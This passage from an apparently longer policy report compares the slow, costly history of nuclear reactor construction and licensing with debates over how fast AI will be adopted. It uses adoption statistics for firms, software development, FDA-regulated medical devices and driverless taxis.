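Pielke cites an official review that found incomplete engineering, late deliveries of prefabricated sections, and inexperienced workers. On some components, 40–80% of the work failed inspection and crews had to redo it. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at a twin project in South Carolina placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed. The South Carolina utilities abandoned their two reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

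Regulation also contributed. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the design, the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of an airliner, and Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building. Some accounts attribute part of the delay to the rule. But the second reactor cost less than the first under the same rules, which suggests that crews and managers were learning.

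### South Korea and China

South Korea copied the French approach and kept to it for longer. One state-owned utility owns, designs and builds all the plants, and in 1984 the country chose a standard design to build repeatedly. According to Lovering and colleagues, overnight costs halved between the first reactor and those the utility started in 1997. Costs rose slightly when Korea introduced a larger model.

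Korean firms have also built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, each in about eight years. This is some evidence of their skill, even though nobody has checked the domestic costs. But in 2012 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts in Korean reactors. The utility had to shut down some reactors and replace cables in others still under construction. Having one powerful customer and close ties between firms can speed up construction, but it can also hide poor quality.

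Liu collected cost data on Chinese nuclear plants from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that developers must file. According to Pielke's summary of the research, China's first large plant, Daya Bay, cost about $5,200 per kilowatt, and the newest Chinese design costs about $1,300. Some of the cheapest plants are still under construction, so their final costs may be higher.

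Liu attributes the decline mainly to replacing imported equipment and labour with Chinese equipment and labour, and finds little evidence that practice alone made builders cheaper. Plants with more domestic content cost much less, but domestic content increased over the same years in which China trained its workforce and built up a steady programme, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Cheap credit also helps Chinese nuclear companies, which borrow at 3–4%. Interest at 3.5% adds only about 9% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build.

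China and South Korea each have a single political authority backing their nuclear programme, as France did, but this alone did not control costs in any of the three countries. Costs stayed under control when the customer also repeated a design its engineers already understood, and rose when it switched to a new one, both in France and at Taishan in China.

### Licences and plants in late 2026

Licensing reform in the United States has wide support in both parties and among technology companies looking for electricity for data centres. But a licence does not ensure that a plant gets built. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC granted combined licences for 14 large reactors, and utilities have finished only the two at Vogtle. They did not finish the others mainly because natural gas was cheap, electricity demand was flat, and costs at Vogtle and in South Carolina were rising sharply.

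The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, cut the fees that developers of new reactor types pay for reviews and set a 25-month target for licensing a proven design at an existing nuclear site. It also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. This change addresses the worry that regulators are too cautious because they are blamed for accidents but not for plants that go unbuilt.

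In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and required it to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. It also required the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Another called for work on ten large reactors to be under way by 2030. The next month Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, and critics warned that the agency was losing its independence. Rewriting so many rules at once could bring back the uncertainty that hurt builders in the 1970s if developers have to design plants before the new rules are settled.

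The NRC has begun to move faster. In March 2026 it approved a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, two years after the developer, TerraPower, applied. The same spring it issued Part 53, licensing rules for reactor types that do not fit the older rules. TerraPower still needs an operating licence and does not expect the plant to supply power before about 2030.

An 18-month limit would have saved Vogtle's owners about two and a half of the sixteen years between their application and the opening of the second reactor. That would have been worthwhile, but the project would still have been very late and far over budget. Reforms that stop the NRC from changing requirements during construction could save more, but only if owners also finish their designs before they start building.

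France has the opposite problem. The government has chosen the sites and the design, but EDF has yet to build the reactors. In February 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced six reactors of a simplified type, the EPR2, in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. A 2023 law lets EDF begin preparatory work before it has a reactor licence, and EDF started levelling the ground at Penly in 2024. By December 2025 it had raised its cost estimate for the six reactors from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion, in 2020 prices and excluding interest. The state plans to lend at least half the money at a subsidised rate, and EDF aimed to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026.

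EDF expects its first EPR2 reactor to open in 2038, sixteen years after Macron's announcement. It connected about 50 reactors to the grid in the sixteen years after Messmer's announcement.

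## Whether AI will meet the same obstacles

Railways and reactors need land, concrete and permission before anyone can use them. An AI model needs none of these from its users, who can open it on a phone minutes after its release. Many people still expect AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did, for roughly these reasons:

1. Proven technologies have usually taken decades to come into wide use.
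2. Institutions such as regulators, courts and public buyers were a main cause of the delay.
3. The same institutions govern AI's most valuable uses, such as treating patients and running public services.
4. AI will not remove these obstacles, and it will not be valuable enough for people to go round them.
5. AI will therefore spread slowly too.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan in April 2025, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. The most detailed critique is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the research group that also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

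### What the history supports

AI resembles the technologies that spread fastest. The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has shortened over two centuries, and small standardised products have spread faster than large custom ones. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

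Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a personal computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project considers hours a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This objection is fair for single decisions, because a doctor can ask AI one question and change a treatment as a result. But AI is unlikely to raise a country's output much unless it does a large share of the work. So the history of earlier technologies is a better guide to how slowly intensive use will grow than to how soon people will try AI.

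The evidence that institutions caused the delay is mixed. They explain much of what went wrong with California's railway, but American factories took about forty years to make full use of electric motors even though they didn't need a regulator's approval. AI could also spread slowly without regulatory obstacles, because firms have to reorganise their work around it, as factories did with electric motors.

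Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification gives some reason to expect a shorter delay for AI, because factories in the model switched almost immediately if they did not need new plants. An accountancy firm can run AI on the computers it already has, so its main obstacle is its attachment to methods it knows well. If the model is right, many offices should adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity, and relaxing regulations would do little to speed them up.

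### Limits outside the technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They describe a long chain of events between a new capability and its effect on society.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try the product on simple tasks. Finally, people and organisations adapt to it, which may require new laws.

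Developers have to test many products in the real world, and Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons why this is slow in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car, for example, takes a long time to encounter enough unusual situations, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while it still makes mistakes. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, each generation of AI would therefore have to wait until people were widely using the previous one. The article also gives the counterargument that an AI system with superhuman coding ability might have general skills that let it improve in other areas without much feedback.

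Safety concerns slow adoption further. Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

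In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology criticized adoption statistics on the grounds that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean only release. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. But almost a year after it released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to select the model automatically, so a better product can remove some barriers quickly.

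They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that were not causing delays, because earlier technology had already made them quick. The slow steps tend to stay slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is plain. They add that competition in law and science is so intense that AI may help everyone produce more without much benefit to society.

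Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these limits would hold even if AI could improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within two to ten years of 2025. But Kapoor and Narayanan say the limits lie outside the systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. For instance, a hospital would still be liable for its patients' deaths even if an AI had written its software.

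They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. They also believe that many of the limits ought to exist, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. This makes their view less reliable as a forecast, because a government in a hurry can lift a limit that exists only by choice.

### Users who do not wait for permission

The AI Futures Project objects that Kapoor and Narayanan study the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. To use the sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff. A doctor can consult a chatbot without any of these steps.

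The two sides disagree about how many doctors use chatbots for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for this purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, so both figures may be right.

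Where bold users can take customers from cautious ones, they determine how quickly a technology is adopted. A software firm that writes code faster with AI forces its rivals to respond. But regulation can hold back even the boldest users. A hospital cannot routinely prescribe a new drug that the FDA has not approved. The benefits of unofficial use are also limited. A doctor who checks treatment plans with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but will see about the same number of patients unless the clinic reorganises its work.

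The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. Few rules stop a laboratory from using its latest model at once. In a survey the project cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If the project is right, AI could change the world before most hospitals and firms have adapted to it.

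This is a strong objection to the idea that slow institutions control AI's most valuable uses, at least for the laboratories, which write their own software and can try a new model the day it becomes available. It is weaker for governments and armed forces, which have their own procurement rules. An official can also ask a chatbot for advice without changing how a ministry pays pensions.

The group also doubts that real-world testing sets a lasting limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may come from AI's inefficient use of data, which could improve. However, learning to drive is easier than proving that a system drives safely. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving system would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no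 more dangerous. A system that learned faster would need just as many miles. Teenagers get a licence after a short test, so the amount of proof required is partly a political choice.

### Nuclear weapons or nuclear energy?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) doubt that governments could hold AI back for long. They ask whether regulation could prevent "explosive growth", which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Arms control has had some effect, but it has not stopped countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

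Their main reason is that AI brings larger gains and stronger rivalry between countries than nuclear energy did. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead, but one that gave up AI capable of most human work would lose far more output and might fall behind its rivals militarily.

They also expect restrictions on training AI to become harder to enforce. They cite estimates from computer vision that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, which would reduce it by a factor of 13 to 100 in five years. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would soon miss systems as capable as those it was meant to control.

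Erdil and Besiroglu give the historical example of Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. But smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Britain repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is unlikely to block explosive growth.

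Britain's failure to contain its spinning machinery shows only that export bans are hard to enforce. Such a ban can fail as soon as a few machines and people who understand them leave the country. Rules about use are easier to enforce because they apply to hospitals and power stations, which cannot easily hide. The machinery also spread very slowly, with an average adoption lag that Fink and colleagues put at 117 years. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves suggest that governments could slow AI's economic effects by banning it from courtrooms and hospitals unless humans supervise it.

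The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. About thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, but only nine have nuclear weapons, so arms control has arguably worked better than its reputation suggests. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute some of this success to enriched uranium being hard to get. They think that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rival states can match the leading models within months.

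They agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that governments would struggle to stop AI from spreading between countries, but still expect organisations to adopt it slowly. They also warn that harms could come quickly even if the benefits come slowly, because an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A *bottleneck* is the slowest necessary step, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose AI makes a share f of a process s times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then

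new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes 30% of a ten-year process ten times faster, the process still takes 10 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 7.3 years. Even if AI did that 30% instantly, the process would take seven years.

| Share of a ten-year process that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
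| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |

Once the steps AI can do are quick, improving its performance on them saves little time, and the large savings come from extending it to more of the process.

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another and that nobody uses the time saved to speed up the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu use a model of the whole economy in which workers and equipment move from automated tasks to the others. If u is the share of tasks that AI cannot cheaply do, output rises by a factor of

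u^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others. With ρ = −1, which they consider plausible, output doubles when AI cannot do 70% of tasks and rises a hundredfold when it cannot do 10%. In the worst case, where ρ is a very large negative number, output rises only 1.4-fold and tenfold, respectively.

This makes the economy as a whole look more flexible than the ten-year process. But they admit that the model assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, and that the gains could take a long time to arrive. Adding workers also cannot shorten every step. A laboratory with extra scientists can run more trials at once, but patients will not respond to treatment any sooner.

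### A century of medical progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI will compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that this progress would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

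Amodei asks how much additional intelligence would achieve in each field, given the other things the field needs. He rejects both the idea that intelligence would transform everything at once and the idea that real-world data and social factors would leave it little to add. He envisions AI doing all of a biologist's work, including directing experiments, but is very sceptical that even this could produce a century of progress in one year.

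By the bottleneck formula, AI can make a process ten times faster only if it speeds up steps that account for at least 90% of the total time, even if those steps then take no time. If a drug spends 4.5 years in the laboratory and 10.5 years in human trials and review, the laboratory work is 30% of the 15-year total. Making the laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total to about 11 years. For the whole process to be ten times faster, and so take 18 months, the trials and review would also have to be finished in about a year.

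Amodei could reply that the number of new treatments per year matters, not how long each one takes. If laboratories found ten times as many good drugs and companies ran ten times as many trials side by side, ten times as many drugs would eventually reach patients each year. But the first of them would arrive only after about 11 years, past the end of Amodei's decade.

Medical progress also happens in rounds, because researchers learn from how patients respond to one treatment before they design the next. Fifty years has room for about three 15-year rounds. Fitting them into five years would limit each to about 18 months.

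So the prediction depends on the 70% of the process that comes after the laboratory. Amodei expects more effective drugs to speed up some of this, because trials are slow largely when drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A company could recruit them sooner, but it might still wait years for results if the disease progresses slowly. Regulators could accept an early sign of benefit instead, as the FDA did with aducanumab, at the risk of approving drugs that do not help.

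AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 from 29% to 58%, about 16% of the drugs that enter human trials would win approval instead of 8%. Companies would also have more reason to overlap stages, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines, because a company that began Phase 3 without waiting for Phase 2 results would waste its money 42% of the time instead of 71%.

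Early trials can be sped up more than late ones. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* explains that early trials are mainly meant to show how a drug behaves in the body, and are small enough to repeat quickly with changes. Phase 3 trials are mainly meant to confirm that a treatment works. A model that predicted patients' responses might eventually replace some of these trials, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against real responses.

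The FDA would face pressure as well. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will ask to run shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes to skip traditional effectiveness trials. It warns the FDA against accepting weaker evidence because discovery is faster.

Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who is more worried about delay. Ball predicts that by the late 2020s companies will announce new drugs in batches while the FDA's backlog reaches a record, and that a company might threaten to move to a country such as the United Arab Emirates. He expects the FDA to eventually clear the backlog in a way that many people consider reckless. But a drug that has only passed tests on a computer is years away from an FDA decision, so the first queues would probably be for trial sites, volunteers and money.

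### AI as a remedy for delay

The AI Futures Project suggests that AI laboratories could use superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. Much weaker systems could take over some of the work that slows agencies down. Whether this would speed up projects depends on what the agencies are waiting for and how opponents of the projects use the same tools.

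An agency with few engineers could use AI when putting a project out to tender, to check its plans for mistakes and compare bids with past prices. In the earlier example of a badly surveyed road, AI could have flagged the survey as inadequate, but someone would still have had to drill into the ground.

Contractors could use AI to find the same mistakes and profit from them. The agency has an advantage because it can correct its plans before contractors see them. But it needs reliable price data, which the American federal government lacks.

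**Permits.** AI could draft an environmental impact statement and sort the public's comments, but it could not shorten a wildlife survey that has to cover a breeding season. It would also make objections easier to write. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 objections and spends an hour answering each. If AI cuts that to six minutes but the number of objections rises to 10,000, the agency saves no time. A judge or parliamentary committee that still read every objection without AI would have ten times as many to read.

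Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of arms race in law. Foarta and Ting's model of contested projects suggests a similar result, because the kind of project an agency chooses depends on its capacity relative to its opponents' strength. If AI strengthened both equally, the agency would still make projects wastefully large or share out the benefits in the same circumstances as before, though it might finish the projects sooner.

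AI would help objectors most where they cannot now afford lawyers and experts. Well-funded groups already have both, and AI would not give anyone the legal right to sue. Governments could limit the effect by setting deadlines and deciding who may object, but they could make these political reforms without AI.

**Approvals.** AI could search medical records for suitable trial volunteers, help choose doses and detect side effects sooner. Better evidence might satisfy even an overcautious regulator. The cautious official in the earlier example required an 80% chance that a drug would work, and so refused one with a 70% chance. If better analysis correctly raised the estimate to 85%, the official would approve the drug under the same threshold. But the official would have to trust the analysis, and would still take the blame if it was wrong.

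AI would help least where a project is waiting for someone to decide. AI could prepare every application for California's railway in a day, but each of the 80 organizations along its first 119 miles would still have to agree.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both sides expect better models and more users, so neither will show which side is right. Kapoor and Narayanan say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. What organisations do after a model's release is more informative.

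| What to observe | If the old obstacles hold | If AI overcomes them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and courts | Staff consult AI, but a person still makes each important decision | Institutions let AI decide many cases without a person checking each one |
| New drugs | Human trials and review still take about ten years | Trials become much shorter without more drugs proving harmful or useless |
| Contested construction projects | Applications and objections both multiply, and decisions take as long as before | Decisions come sooner, even when opponents also use AI |
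| Countries with access to the same models | Use in regulated fields differs widely and for many years | Strict countries relax their rules to keep up with rivals |
| A serious accident involving AI | New restrictions last for years, as they did after Three Mile Island | Governments soon lift restrictions because they are too costly |
| Faster research inside AI laboratories | Output elsewhere grows at its usual pace | Large gains soon follow in medicine and manufacturing |

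Advertising agencies and software firms need no regulator's approval to use AI for most tasks, so their experience can help show what slows adoption elsewhere. If they also take many years to become much more productive, the main obstacle is probably the cost of reorganising work. If their productivity rises quickly while that of hospitals with the same models does not, rules and liability are the more likely cause.

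The evidence from medicine will take years to arrive. At the average pace of the 2010s, a drug that entered human trials in 2026 would finish Phase 2 in about 2032 and win approval around 2037. A Phase 2 pass rate well above 29% would therefore be an earlier sign that AI was choosing better drugs, but it would not show that trials had become faster.

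## How fast AI is being adopted in firms, regulated professions and government

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI. People tend to quote the number of users if they expect AI to spread quickly and the share of firms if they expect it to spread slowly. Both figures can be right, because a person can try a chatbot in a minute, while a firm may need years to reorganise its work around one.

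### What the adoption figures count

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | Anyone who used them that week, for work or not |
| Americans using generative AI for work | About 41% (November 2025) | People, however rarely they use it |
| American firms using AI | 22% (July 2026) | Firms of any size, for any business function |
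| The same, weighted by employment | 32% (winter 2025–26) | Large firms count for more |
| American working hours spent using generative AI | 5.7% (August 2025) | Workers' own estimates |
| Large companies scaling up AI agents | 40% (August 2026) | Companies with revenue above $1 billion |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on profit | 37% (August 2026) | Managers' own estimates |

AI use differs widely between countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

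The Census figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only for its accounts could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The share of firms answering yes rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% at the end of the year, but much of that increase came from the new wording.

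Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms nationally used AI, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. By August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it, according to Dror Poleg's *Data Dashboard*.

Individuals report more use than firms do. About 41% of people use generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Some of them probably use it without telling their managers, and many work for the large firms that the unweighted firm figure undercounts.

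On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in about eight months. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its growth rate k is about 0.38 per year, and it would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is more than twice as fast as the typical technology in Greene and colleagues' records, but the estimate relies on two rounded figures and could easily be wrong by several years.

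Firms expect steady growth. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Their forecasts used to be too high. TechInformed reports that in 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecast from late 2025 was almost exactly right.

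Hours of use are a better guide to AI's effect on output. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Workers said it saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. Even if they spent all that time on extra work, output would rise by less than 2%.

The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This could be the early part of a J-curve, in which gains follow an initial dip, or a sign that AI is falling short of expectations.

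### Software, where firms set their own rules

Software is a good test of the obstacles inside firms, because outsiders seldom block AI adoption there and AI tools for programmers have improved faster than most.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck formula roughly explains why releases rose less than coding. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The rest of the work includes testing, review and deciding what to build. Some of the extra coding may also have produced code that nobody needed.

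*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so its results are probably better than average.

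Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI's contribution to this rise is less clear. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a 46% rise. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. However, these methods may understate gains that grow with use.

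The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes increased, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more.

Old code limited the benefit of AI, much as old buildings limited the benefit of electric motors. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, so its age may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

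Review became the main bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded largely by letting AI review the work. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

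The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, suggesting that quality did not collapse. But that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in five years. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where maintainers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. Reviewing AI's code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human code.

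The company could relax this check because it had set the check itself. A hospital or an aircraft maker often has no such choice.

Figures from He and colleagues also show why AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of what their customers gain. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. The cost of AI per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026, as The Business Times reported, but its customers' output may have grown much more slowly.

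### Medicine: many authorised devices, little paid use

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA classes most AI devices as moderate risk, and their makers usually apply through a process called 510(k). They must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and performance to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route, called *de novo*. Only high-risk devices need full approval based on clinical evidence.

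Software changes more often than a scanner or a pacemaker, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Since 2022, the law has let companies submit a plan for future changes along with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

Companies are still getting devices authorised despite this process. Golshani and Joseph (2026) report in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* that the FDA authorised fewer than two AI devices a year on average between 1995 and 2014, but 331 in 2025. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

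The evidence behind these devices is thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had tested three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The search may have missed some studies, but a regulator concerned mainly with avoiding harm would probably not have authorised so many devices on this evidence.

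Better trials of medical AI are possible. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening cut the work of reading scans by 44% without an increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

Few patients receive AI services that insurers pay for separately. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined insurance claims from 2018 to 2023 for about 16 million American adults. Doctors billed for AI software in the care of 8,272 of them, about one in 1,900. Annual use grew about twentyfold, from 335 services to 6,939, but a single service that estimates blood flow from heart scans accounted for three-quarters of all use.

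These claims leave out AI built into scanners and software that hospitals buy with their own money. In a federal survey for 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using some predictive AI connected to their patient records. A hospital can answer yes if it uses one such tool in one department, so that figure, like the Census figure for firms, is a poor measure of how heavily AI is used.

Payment is a larger obstacle than authorisation for many products. Medicare paid about a third of radiologists' claims for AI software between 2018 and 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* explains that Medicare has no specific payment for AI that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, so hospitals generally absorb the cost. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a separate payment category for clinical software. The proposal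 includes 36 billing codes, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*.

The FDA authorised the heart-scan service in November 2014, Medicare began paying hospitals for it in 2018, and it got a permanent billing code in 2024. Three to five years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a successful product takes to get from authorisation to regular payment. Common use takes longer, since most insured patients had still never encountered the service nine years after authorisation. Software that needs neither authorisation nor separate payment may take less time.

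A doctor can ask a general chatbot about a case without waiting for the FDA, because the FDA regulates products that companies sell for medical purposes and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states. The doctor remains liable for the decision and must protect the patient's privacy. The law also exempts administrative software from FDA regulation, along with some tools that advise doctors, if the doctor can check the basis for the advice.

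In the American Medical Association's survey for 2024, 66% of doctors used some form of AI, up from 38% a year earlier. Writing notes, billing and drafting discharge instructions were among the most common uses. Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes has spread quickly, but its benefits vary. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one such tool cut the time spent writing notes by about 10%, and another made no clear difference.

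No device on the FDA's list uses generative AI. This may be because the agency is cautious, or because companies prefer to sell products that don't need its permission. In March 2026 the FDA gave one chatbot for patients "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with reviewers but is not an authorisation.

In August the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the agency suggested examining the devices somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages: a broad test of knowledge and safety, then evidence from real or realistic cases. The FDA's discussion paper does not bind the agency, so companies still do not know what they will have to prove.

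### Driverless taxis

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. The project, which became Waymo, started charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, nine years later, in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020, eleven years after testing began, it opened a driverless service there to the general public. Arizona had welcomed tests since 2015 and imposed few rules, so most of the delay came from making the cars work and gaining confidence that they were safe.

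California required more permits, with one state agency licensing the vehicles and another licensing the taxi service. In August 2023 Waymo won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department complained that driverless cars had blocked its crews, but the city could only object and had no power to veto the decision.

Two months later, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the accident ended one company's service but, unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, did not stop the technology.

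By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber's drivers complete about that many trips worldwide every 15 minutes. Waymo's own researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

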